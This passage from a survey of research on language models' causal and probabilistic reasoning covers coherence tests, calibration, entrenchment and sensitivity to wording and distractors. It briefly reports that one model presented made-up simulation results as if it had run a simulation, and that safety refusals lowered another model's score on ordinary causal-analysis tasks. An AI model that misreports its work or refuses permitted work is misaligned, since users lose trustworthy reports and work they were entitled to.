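A higher score is not necessarily a better one, because the stories do not state how strong the causes are. Dettki describes each model's judgments with a formula for the probability of the effect when n of the two causes are present:

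P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m)ⁿ

Here m is the strength of each cause and b is the chance that something unmentioned produces the effect. If each cause occurs half the time, explaining away should be about 0.42 with strong causes and little background (m = 0.9, b = 0.05), but only about 0.13 with weaker causes and more background (m = 0.5, b = 0.3). The students' figure was close to the second value. Models whose answers showed strong explaining away and were consistent with independence had fitted values of m and b near the first pair. So the students may partly have been allowing for other causes, as people often must, while the models treated the stated causes as nearly the only ones. The prompts did not specify whether to allow for other causes. Doing so would not justify the violations of independence.

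In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) made the questions harder to answer from memory by replacing the variable names with random strings such as "u8jzPde0Ig". They also inserted irrelevant text, either dummy Latin or sentences from another story. Models could still have learned from textbooks how explaining away works in general, but they could not have learned any facts about the randomly named variables.

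The irrelevant text weakened explaining away in many models and made violations of independence more common, though they were still less common than among the students. Asking the models to reason step by step largely restored explaining away. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed across all eight combinations of names, irrelevant text and prompting, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite varied a good deal when it answered directly. The students never saw the irrelevant text or the random names, so it is not known whether models resist distraction better than people do.

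### Estimating effects from data

An analyst has to decide whether the data can answer a causal question before estimating the answer. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tests twelve AI agents on both steps. A program creates a hidden causal model, generates data from it and has a language model write a matching story. The agent receives the story and the data, writes and runs code, and submits an answer. Some questions can't be answered from the causal graph and data, and the correct response to those is to abstain.

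In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. Soil permeability affects both irrigation and erosion, but nobody has measured it. Because of this hidden confounder, comparing irrigated with unirrigated fields gives a misleading estimate of irrigation's effect. The subsidy is an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only through the treatment. An analyst can use an instrument to find the average effect by making further assumptions, for example that irrigation has the same effect on every field. The causal graph alone does not justify these assumptions.

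Every agent recovered the causal graphs from the stories almost perfectly. Deciding whether the graph allowed an estimate was much harder, and the most common error was to claim that an estimate was possible when it was not, usually because of an instrument. The pass rates below cover questions with a right-or-wrong answer, including those where the agent should abstain, and are averages over three runs of a 100-task exam modelled on real datasets and a harder 200-task exam.

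| Agent | Realistic exam | Hard exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% | 90.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 69.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.5% | 83.9% |
| GLM 5.3 | 72.8% | 73.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59.2% | 47.4% |

Safety refusals lowered Claude Fable 5.1's result on the realistic exam. For the hard exam, Leban and colleagues left out stories that had triggered a refusal in a trial run.

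Agents could make good decisions and still produce poor estimates. On the hard exam, where many variables were available only through noisy measurements, GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate but came fourth overall. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, came first because its numerical answers were better. GPT-6 Astra scored lower mainly because of its uncertainty intervals. A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time, but the agents' intervals did so less often on both exams. In three quarters of the misses, the estimate was close to the true value, but the agent was overconfident and gave too narrow an interval.

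These results are harder than CLadder scores to attribute to prior exposure, because the stories and data are new and many answers are numbers or sets of variables instead of yes or no. But the program is now public, so future models could learn its regularities too.

Some agents answered nearly every answerable question correctly but abstained on only about half of the unanswerable ones. CLadder cannot measure this weakness because its only possible answers are yes and no.

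## Whether models' probabilities are coherent and follow the evidence

The agents that estimated causal effects from data were overconfident, but that is only one way for a probability to be wrong. Researchers can check a model's probabilities for three things:

- **Accuracy** is agreement with what happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the events to which it gives a 70% chance will occur.
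- **Coherence** is agreement with the model's other probabilities. A model that gives snow a 70% chance should give no snow 30%.
- **Correct updating** is a change of the size that Bayes' rule requires when new evidence arrives.

A model can do well on one of calibration, coherence and updating, and badly on another. Suppose it snows on 20% of winter mornings where Anna lives. A model that gives snow a probability of 20% and no snow 80% every morning is calibrated and coherent, but if it still gives snow 20% after reading that snow is falling, it has failed to update.

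The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average of (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

### Where the probabilities come from

A language model computes probabilities for tokens, not for facts. For a multiple-choice question, researchers can read the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D at the point where the model answers and rescale them so they add up to 1. They can also ask the question many times and count how often the model gives each answer, or ask the model to state a percentage.

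Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared these methods in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions in each of seven languages. They also had the models hedge in words, such as "probably", and used native speakers' ratings to turn the hedges into numbers. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among ten samples, verbal hedges and, last, stated percentages. When stating percentages, the models favoured multiples of 5 and sometimes reported less than 25% confidence in an answer they had picked from four options, although the most likely of four options must have a probability of at least 25%.

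The advantage of token probabilities disappeared when the models answered in their own words. A correct answer can be phrased in many ways, so its tokens can have a low probability even when the model is certain of the fact. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) measured this effect by fixing each model's answer and stated confidence and changing only the text before the answer. The answers' average token probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them, which asked for a best guess and a probability.

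The change also affected which answers looked most certain. Token probabilities ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 57% of the time in the bare context and 76% in the original one, compared with 70% for stated confidence. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, which method ranked answers better depended on the context. Any claim about a model's probability therefore has to include how the researcher obtained it. The tests of frontier models described below use the numbers models state.

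### Bets that cannot lose

Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.60 and its opposite 0.50, and each probability is the price in dollars at which the model would buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if that outcome occurs. The model would pay $1.10 for both tickets, but exactly one of them will pay $1, so it is certain to lose $0.10. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. If the two prices added up to $0.90, a bettor could make a certain profit by buying both tickets from the model.

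The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities allows no Dutch book exactly when it is coherent. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turn this into a measure. They look for the set of bets with the largest guaranteed profit, with total stakes of at most 1. If bᵢ is the stake on event i, pᵢ is the model's probability, and Mᵢⱼ is 1 when event i occurs in outcome j and 0 when it doesn't, the bettor's profit in outcome j is

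sum over i of bᵢ × (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)

A negative stake is a bet against the event. We choose the stakes to make t as large as possible while keeping the profit in every outcome at least t. Profits are linear in the stakes, so linear programming, a standard optimisation method, solves this exactly. For the prices 0.60 and 0.50, the best bet puts half a unit against each event and earns 0.05.

This profit is also the distance to the nearest coherent set of probabilities. Moving each price by 0.05, to 0.55 and 0.45, is the smallest change that makes them add up to 1. The method doesn't require knowing the outcome, so it also works for future events.

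Andrews and Sarkar gave models 60 days of a stock's returns and asked for probabilities for the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked about all 14 events made up of one, two or three of these ranges, each in a separate conversation. In one case, a model gave 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to one or the other, although the first two add up to only 0.7833. A bettor using these probabilities as prices would earn 0.011 units whatever the stock did by betting a third of a unit on each of the two separate events and a third against the combined one.

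Across 15 models and 100 such cases, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. This is about a 100-fold difference, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91), but this result is tentative because some of the models may have seen the outcomes in training.

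The other experiments used only GPT-OSS-120B. Adding a short irrelevant note to the prompt raised the model's incoherence by up to an order of magnitude. The largest increases came from a note saying "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" and one about a user with no forecasting knowledge whose gut feeling was 70%. Notes about a phone battery at 70% and a morning coffee also had significant effects. A number in a note can make forecasts incoherent by pulling them towards it. For example, if the estimates for an event and its opposite initially add up to 1 and both move towards 70%, their sum will exceed 1. This can't explain the effect of the coffee note. A user's optimism might be weak evidence about the stock, but the new probabilities should still be coherent.

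Incoherence fell when the prompt included a count of past returns in each range, but rose when the prompt told the model to count them itself or included a news headline about the company. Random variation explains little of the incoherence, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five repetitions.

Asking about all 14 events in one prompt almost eliminated the incoherence. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found a similar effect with questions about future events, such as whether a film would score at least 95% on a review site. When they asked related questions in separate conversations, nearly every combination of model and rule allowed a Dutch book in more than half of the question sets. Within one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. The models can apparently apply the rules when they see their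 earlier answers. But a model that has written 60% for an event can get 40% for its opposite by subtraction, so coherence within a conversation is weak evidence that either number reflects a stable estimate.

### The law of total probability

Many questions depend on something unstated. For example, whether to believe a report depends on whether its source is careful. In *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026), models had to infer such hidden facts from records. One item concerns the possible closure of a textile plant. Three sources have reported on it, and the prompt includes track records for some of them. The correct probabilities are:

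- the plant will close: 0.307
- the Vigoum Gazette is a careful source: 0.258
- the plant will close, if the Gazette is careful: 0.114
- the plant will close, if the Gazette is careless: 0.374

The law of total probability says that the first number must be an average of the last two, weighted by how likely the Gazette is to be careful or careless:

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked for each number in a separate call, then compared the model's direct answer with the average computed from its other answers. Potash measured the gap in log odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%. To separate stable inconsistency from sensitivity to phrasing, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings and estimated the gap that remained after allowing for variation between wordings.

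| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Error against the truth | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1,100 |

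The average gap varies about 4.5-fold across models. The persistent gap can be larger than the average one because it comes from fewer questions and gives more weight to large gaps. The persistent gap was statistically distinguishable from zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. GLM and Gemini have the same average gap, but GLM's comes mostly from answers that change with the wording, so averaging over several wordings should reduce it. Gemini's answers change about as much, but part of its inconsistency remains under every wording. These persistent gaps differ in direction from question to question, so no fixed correction would remove them.

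Within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, since two different answers to the same question can't both be right. The gap is still useful as a warning, because computing it doesn't require knowing the truth, but it doesn't show which answer to trust. The average built from a model's other answers was closer to the truth than its direct answer on only 39% to 49% of questions, depending on the model.

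The models had little trouble with simple calculations. When an item asked about a single claim and stated every probability, no model's average gap exceeded 0.055. The gaps were largest when the prompt described the probabilities in words such as "almost always" and the target claim combined several smaller claims. On those items, Haiku's average gap was 0.80 and GPT-6.1 Sol's was 0.16.

Longer reasoning was not associated with greater coherence. The two most coherent models reasoned the least, though they also differ from the other models in many ways. Comparing one model's answers to different wordings of the same question is a better test, and the answers with longer reasoning were also no more coherent in that comparison.

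The models were almost perfectly consistent on a separate set of items that tested interventions, with one exception involving batteries. DeepSeek gave the correct probability for every part of the calculation, which should have led to 0.605. But when asked directly what would happen if a battery were charged slowly, it answered 0.6735, exactly the rate among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly. This answer did not adjust for the production line, a confounder whose effect DeepSeek had described correctly in its other answers. GLM made the same mistake on another question about the same batteries.

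### Why a belief should not drift in a known direction

The law of total probability also applies to a model's own future beliefs. In the earlier example, a model gives answer A a 90% probability and hears from a user who is right 60% of the time. Before the user speaks, the model can work out what might happen:

- The user says B with probability 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42, and the probability of A falls to 0.857.
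- The user says A with probability 0.58, and the probability of A rises to 0.931.

The expected future belief is 0.42 × 0.857 + 0.58 × 0.931 = 0.90, which is the present belief. A rational agent can expect its belief to change, but not to rise or fall on average, because it should already have adjusted for any change it expected. Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value a martingale.

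He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, use this property to detect entrenchment, the tendency to move further towards whatever one already believed. They measure a model's belief before and after a step of reasoning and fit a straight line across many questions:

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × prior belief + error

The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. If the score is zero, the starting belief doesn't help predict the change. If it is 0.10, a belief that starts at 0.9 changes by 0.08 more, on average, than one that starts at 0.1, so high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones.

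The beliefs in this study are not token probabilities or stated numbers. GPT-4o read each step of the reasoning and rated how strongly it supported the claim. On small samples, its ratings correlated at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two human raters. The questions came from forecasting sites, from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views, and from reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. These are the scores without a system prompt, and an asterisk marks those that differ significantly from zero:

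| Model | Forecasting, step by step | Opinions, step by step | Paper reviews, step by step | Forecasting, debate | Opinions, debate | Paper reviews, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067* | 0.073* | −0.044 | 0.094 | 0.189* |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021* | 0.050* | 0.068* | 0.056 | 0.085 | 0.037 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034* | 0.116* | 0.103* | −0.093 | 0.074 | 0.134 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076* | 0.121* | 0.101* | −0.020 | 0.097 | 0.088 |
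| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035* | 0.142* | 0.089* | 0.008 | 0.090 | 0.117 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018* | 0.104* | 0.082* | 0.010 | 0.110* | 0.175* |

With two other prompts included, 51 of the 54 scores for step-by-step reasoning were positive. They averaged 0.037 on forecasting, 0.086 on paper reviews and 0.103 on opinions. Only debate on forecasting questions produced no significant score for any model or prompt.

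Telling the models to think critically barely helped. The average score was 0.072 with that instruction, 0.075 with no system prompt and 0.082 with an instruction to hold on to the initial view, and these differences are within the margin of error. Step-by-step reasoning produced three negative scores, all on paper reviews when the models were told to hold on to the initial view, even though that instruction should have had the opposite effect.

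A positive score can occur without entrenchment. The martingale property holds for an agent's own expectations, and averages over real questions will match those expectations only if its first beliefs were calibrated. A model that started out too cautious and then reasoned well would also move away from 50% and score above zero. Its accuracy should then improve, but on forecasting questions He et al. found that scores further from zero went with worse Brier scores. At a score of about 0.04, the forecasts were worse than always saying 50%. He et al. found no such link on paper reviews. The models they tested are now old, and only DeepSeek R1 was a reasoning model.

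### Comparisons with the correct posterior

When a problem states every relevant probability, researchers can calculate the correct probability after the evidence (the posterior) and compare the model's answer with it. Filbry and colleagues built such a problem around invented proteins. The prompt lists eight classes of protein, a starting probability for each, the chances of different experimental readings, and the results so far. The model then states its new probabilities and chooses the next experiment, up to a total of six.

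Without reasoning, all five open models in the test ended up giving the true class over 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments. The newer models often identified the most likely class but gave it too much or too little probability. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came close to the exact posterior, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal agent.

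In a harder version, the posterior has no exact formula and has to be estimated by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this without being told, but it could not run a simulation and reported made-up results as if it had run one. Once it had access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal agent.

These results seem to conflict with Potash's finding that longer reasoning didn't improve coherence, probably because the tasks differ. When the prompt states how strong the evidence is, updating is a calculation, and written steps help with calculations. Potash's models made most of their errors where they had to judge the strength of the evidence themselves. But reasoning can help there too. Filbry and colleagues also had models play Twenty Questions, where the models had to judge how well each animal fitted the answers. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B's probabilities mostly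 agreed with its own judgments for up to ten questions.

Another approach is to train a model to imitate correct updating. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026), a model recommends one of three flights in each of five rounds and learns after each round which one the user preferred. It has to infer how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. The team compared two versions of Gemma 2 9B, one fine-tuned on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant and the other on the user's true choices.

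The version trained on the Bayesian assistant agreed with it on 84% of test questions, and the version trained on true choices agreed on 69%. The untrained model was near the 33% expected from guessing. True choices make worse training data because in the early rounds they depend on preferences the model can't yet know, while the assistant's recommendation is the best inference from the evidence so far. But the comparison favours the first version, since the test measures agreement with the assistant it was trained on.

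Probes and interventions suggest that the training changed the model's internal beliefs as well as its final answers. A linear probe recovered the correct beliefs about the user's preferences more accurately from the Bayesian-trained version. Inserting different beliefs into that version's middle layers changed its recommendations to some extent, and transferring its beliefs into the other version made the other version agree more with the ideal assistant. The transfer closed only part of the gap, so the two versions also differ in how they use their beliefs.

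### Training models to be coherent

A model that predicts its training text perfectly can still give incoherent answers. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) proves this with a corpus written in equal parts by two writers, one who always asserts a certain claim and one who always denies it. Suppose the first writes 70% of the formal texts and 30% of the informal ones. The best possible predictor of this corpus will then give the claim a probability of 70% after a formal question and 30% after an informal one. A bettor could buy a ticket on the claim at 0.30, sell it at 0.70, and gain 0.40 for certain.

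The style of a text in the corpus is evidence about who wrote it, but the style of a user's question is not evidence about whether the claim is true. More training data of the same kind would not remove the problem, because the training objective includes no comparison between answers to the same question asked in two styles.

Dragonevskiy added a penalty to the fine-tuning of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, equal to the guaranteed profit a bettor could make from the model's answers about a claim and its negation, or about one claim in two formats. Two of the four runs in the first experiment went wrong, because a model can also avoid this penalty by giving every claim 50% or by being completely sure of a consistent set of falsehoods, and both happened. A second version added a penalty for inaccurate probabilities on statements known to be true or false. Over ten runs, the typical guaranteed profit from negations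 was 0.0015, compared with 0.282 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.118 with the accuracy penalty alone. The second version did not reduce accuracy on facts.

The method was less reliable on a model with 7 billion parameters. Incoherence on negations fell to zero, but in one of the four runs the model lost its ability to tell true statements from false ones. The model had also looked fairly coherent before training, partly because it gave nearly every statement a probability close to 0 or 1.

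Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, studied a different kind of instability by asking Llama 3.1 8B to answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one sequence. The model's earlier answers contain no new evidence, so its average probabilities should stay the same, but they drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Starting the sequence with five independently sampled answers removed most of the drift, as did fine-tuning the model to make its early predictions match its later ones.

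Less drift did not always mean better calibration. On a test of common-sense questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.107 when the model answered directly, 0.197 with the five sampled answers, and 0.067 with both the sampled answers and fine-tuning. The probabilities may also have settled partly because the model copied its own earlier answers, in which case their stability would be weak evidence of what it originally estimated.

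### People are incoherent too

People would fail these tests too. In the conjunction fallacy, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous, people judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. No practical reasoner can be perfectly coherent. Dragonevskiy points out that checking a large set of logically related claims for coherence is NP-complete, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) also notes that a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that don't form a valid probability distribution, so incoherent answers can still be sincere.

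The comparison with people justifies a lower standard, but models' errors still differ from people's. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared people with two models on questions such as how likely a man is to be a pilot. When they were first asked how strong the evidence was, the models gave different answers to the other probability questions, but people didn't. Someone who knows the usual errors in human judgment may therefore miss a model's errors.

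Forecasts can be useful without being perfectly coherent. A guaranteed profit of 0.002, like GPT-OSS-120B's, would make no difference to most decisions. Forecasts can also be perfectly coherent but inaccurate, as when a forecaster is certain of one absurd outcome. But repairing an incoherent set of forecasts has a small guaranteed benefit. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.60 that an event will happen and 0.50 that it won't. Changing these to 0.55 and 0.45 reduces the sum of their squared errors from 0.41 to 0.405 if the event happens, and from 0.61 to 0.605 if it doesn't. The gain is for the pair as a whole, and if the event happens, the original 0.60 was the more accurate forecast of that event alone.

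Incoherence matters more when a system combines many probabilities. The research organisation LawZero has proposed a "Scientist AI" that would answer some questions by averaging over possible explanations of the evidence, weighting each by the probability the model gives it. Averaging answers to reworded questions would cancel errors that vary with the wording, but not persistent ones. Persistent errors typically shifted Gemini 3.8 Flash's probabilities by about 7 percentage points when those probabilities were near 50%.

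## Answers that change with wording, order and irrelevant detail

A typo, a new order of answer options or an unrelated paragraph gives a model no evidence about the answer, so it should not change the model's probabilities. Researchers test this by giving the model two versions of each question that differ only in one such detail and comparing the answers pair by pair.

Overall accuracy can hide changes in individual answers. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models descriptions of people in a line and asked whether one person was in front of another. When they added sentences about a separate group of people, GPT-5-mini's accuracy barely changed, but 14.8% of its answers went from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right.

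### Random variation and systematic pushes

Averaging over equivalent prompts helps separate random variation from a consistent shift in one direction. For example, a researcher could ask a model in four wordings how likely Anna's train is to be late, then repeat all four questions with the sentence "Anna lives at 90 Mill Road" added and compare the average answers.

| Wording | Without the address | With the address | Change |
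|---|---|---|---|
| First | 41% | 53% | +12 |
| Second | 49% | 57% | +8 |
| Third | 44% | 55% | +11 |
| Fourth | 46% | 55% | +9 |
| Average | 45% | 55% | +10 |

The estimates vary by a few points across wordings, and averaging them removes most of that variation. The address raises the estimate in every wording, so its effect remains in the average.

Averaging over prompts can also cancel a systematic bias, but only if the set of prompts balances it. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) describes a question about which type of energy a radiator gives off, with the options heat, light, solar and electrical. A small model, Phi-3 mini, answered "A" in all four rotations of the options, so it was right only when heat came first. In the other three orders it still gave heat 44%, 44% and 32% of the probability, and the rest went to a different wrong option each time. Heat's average probability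 over the four orders is clearly the highest, because each wrong option benefits from position A only once.

In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) shuffled the answer options in 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. One model with 7 billion parameters lost 150 correct answers and gained 158. Random variation and always answering "A" would both produce roughly equal losses and gains. Random variation is the likelier explanation because the model chose the five letters about equally often and, across five runs of the same prompt, gave the same answer every time on only 35% of questions. GPT-5, by contrast, lost three correct answers and gained two.

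### Rewording and reformatting

Early tests changed only separators, capital letters and spaces. Other tests compared paraphrases of the same instruction, and *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama 2 70B.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on many such changes. Human annotators and a language model checked samples of the altered questions and found that 99.8% still contained everything needed to answer them. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

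| Model | Typos, spacing and missing words | Padding with symbols or blank lines | Added personas or emotional phrases | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Each figure is for the most harmful change in its group, so a typical change does less damage. The small effect of paraphrasing may be misleading because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that it may have made the questions easier by standardising their language. The cause of the larger drops is less clear, but a typo often breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens, which could explain part of the effect.

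Romanou and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the prompt. If p is the share of a question's versions that the model answers correctly, then

total variance = variance of p across questions + average of p(1 − p)

The first term is zero if all questions are equally hard, and the second is zero if the model's success never depends on the version. The second term made up about half of the total in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. Each version was run only once, so these shares include random variation and are upper limits on the effect of wording.

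Changing the instructions had little effect on the reasoning models that Ku tested. GPT-5 scored 98.8% with a bare question, 98.6% with a prompt that assigned the role of an expert instructor and prescribed a method, and 98.6% when told to reply with only a letter. Even the 7-billion-parameter model, which had plenty of room to change, stayed between 56.6% and 57.9%. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) likewise found no statistically reliable shift from paraphrasing 262 questions about what to protect first, such as a dog or a watercolour left out in the rain.

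Other rewordings had large effects. When Jiang and Zhai replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right" in the same puzzles, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 93.1% to 70.9%. The new words biased the model towards answering "yes", which it did for 78% of the new questions, although "yes" was correct for only half.

Describing the same options as gains or as losses also changes models' answers. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this framing effect on seven models released in 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. All seven shifted in the opposite direction from people, by an average of about a third of the answer scale, so an audit that looked only for the human error would miss the effect.

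### The order of options and premises

A model that favours the first option may be responding to its position or to the letter A. To separate the two, *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave three models the answer options for 400 legal questions without the questions themselves. It placed the correct answer in each of the four positions and also examined the effect of changing the labels. Position had a larger effect than the labels.

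A preference for certain positions explains only part of the effect of option order. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) used questions with 20 options, only three of which were serious candidates for the model's answer. Rearranging those three among their own positions changed 14.0% of Qwen3-8B's answers. Rearranging only the other 17 changed 15.3%, although the three serious candidates kept their positions and letters. For Gemma 4 12B, the figures were 7.2% and 6.0%. The order of options that a model has effectively ruled out can therefore change which serious candidate it picks.

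Some tests shuffle the premises of a logic problem, which does not change its conclusion. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) recounts a 2024 experiment in which performance fell by more than 30% when the premises were not in the order a step-by-step solution would use them. The usual explanation is that a model writes its solution from left to right and does best when the premises appear in the order it needs them.

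In Jiang and Zhai's puzzles, shuffling the premises changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Rewriting premises as well, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" became "Bob is behind Amy", lowered accuracy by another 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 for GPT-5. The small effect of shuffling is only weak evidence that newer models have overcome the effect of order, because the questions always concerned the two ends of the line, and a single premise about Amy is enough to show which end she is at. A model that takes this shortcut doesn't need to join the premises into a chain, so their order matters less.

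Reordering premises can also help. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that reversing them significantly reduced human-like fallacies in most of the models it tested.

A model's hidden states can vary with the order of information in a prompt even when its answer stays the same. In *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, Tao (2026) gave 16 small models rules such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2, mixed with irrelevant ones, and asked for G(F(3)). Each problem appeared in 50 orders. The more accurate models had hidden states that differed more clearly between orders, with rank correlations of 0.62 to 0.86. Tao did not intervene on the hidden states, so the study doesn't show whether the more accurate models use the information about order.

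### Irrelevant text and arbitrary numbers

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added three kinds of text to existing tests: a random document, a random chat history, and a passage written to resemble relevant material. They filtered out additions that could help with the answer. These are the scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions:

| Model | Question alone | Random document | Random chat | Similar-looking passage |
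|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 81.6 | 76.5 | 76.7 | 76.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.2 | 75.3 | 65.9 | 73.2 |

Random text is a cleaner test than text that resembles evidence, which may mislead a careful reader too. On some other tests, similar-looking passages did far more harm than random text. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on questions that require combining several documents fell from 84.0% to 81.0% with a random document, and to 33.0% with similar-looking passages. Lee and colleagues found that models put disproportionate attention on the distracting text, especially when they answered wrongly. This fits the idea that distractors draw attention away from the useful text, though it doesn't show that the attention caused the errors.

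Numbers can pull an estimate towards themselves, as happened with the irrelevant notes that exposed a model's forecasts to a Dutch book. This is anchoring. Kraishan measured it with pairs of business scenarios that differed only in whether they contained an arbitrary number:

anchoring score = (average answer with the number − average answer without it) / length of the scale

A positive score means movement towards the number. The average score was 0.163, or about 1.6 steps on a scale from 0 to 10, and all seven models had positive scores, from 0.11 to 0.20. There were only five pairs of scenarios, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

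In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) estimated which internal connections contribute to anchoring in Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured anchoring by the gap between a model's scores for the correct option and the option matching the anchor. Within each model, much the same connections mattered for low and high anchors. The connections found in a base model carried over less reliably to the version trained as an assistant, so assistant training probably changes which connections matter.

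### Supporting, false and irrelevant evidence

Ignoring irrelevant text is only half of the task, since a model should also respond to text that does bear on the answer. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, varied the kind of evidence and asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o for an answer and a stated confidence. These are GPT-4o's results on 200 school science questions:

| Evidence in the prompt | Stated confidence | Accuracy |
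|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| Supporting passage | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| Incomplete: about half of that passage | 94.8% | 82.0% |
| Contradictory: the passage plus negations of half its sentences | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| Coincidental: the right answer, reached by a guess or vague memory | 90.2% | 88.0% |
| Conflicting: false statements in place of the true ones | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Irrelevant: a passage for another question | 86.1% | 70.0% |

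Irrelevant passages, which should not have affected confidence, lowered it by 6.4 points, more than false passages did. In a follow-up, passages from a different subject area affected the models less than irrelevant passages from the same subject area. GPT-4o was almost as confident with contradictory evidence as with purely supporting evidence, perhaps because it had already learned many of the facts and could identify the true sentences.

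The results for false evidence are harder to judge because the stated confidence applies to whatever answer the model gives. A model that adopts the answer in a false passage can therefore remain confident without having ignored the evidence. Two models, both now old, responded differently on school arithmetic. False working raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's confidence from 74.0% to 93.1% while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%, but it slightly lowered GPT-4o's confidence.

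A conditional sentence can also be probable when its first part (A) is irrelevant to its second (B). "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working" is probably true in the sense that the TV is likely to work, but the socks have nothing to do with it. People usually find such sentences less acceptable than ones in which A supports B. Orth, Mondorf and Plank (2026), in *If Probable, Then Acceptable?*, used 144 conditionals from an earlier study of people, in which A supported B, counted against it or was irrelevant to it. They asked models for the probability of B given A, the probability of "if A, then B", and the acceptability of the whole sentence. They then estimated how conditional probability and relevance separately affected the ratings of the whole sentence.

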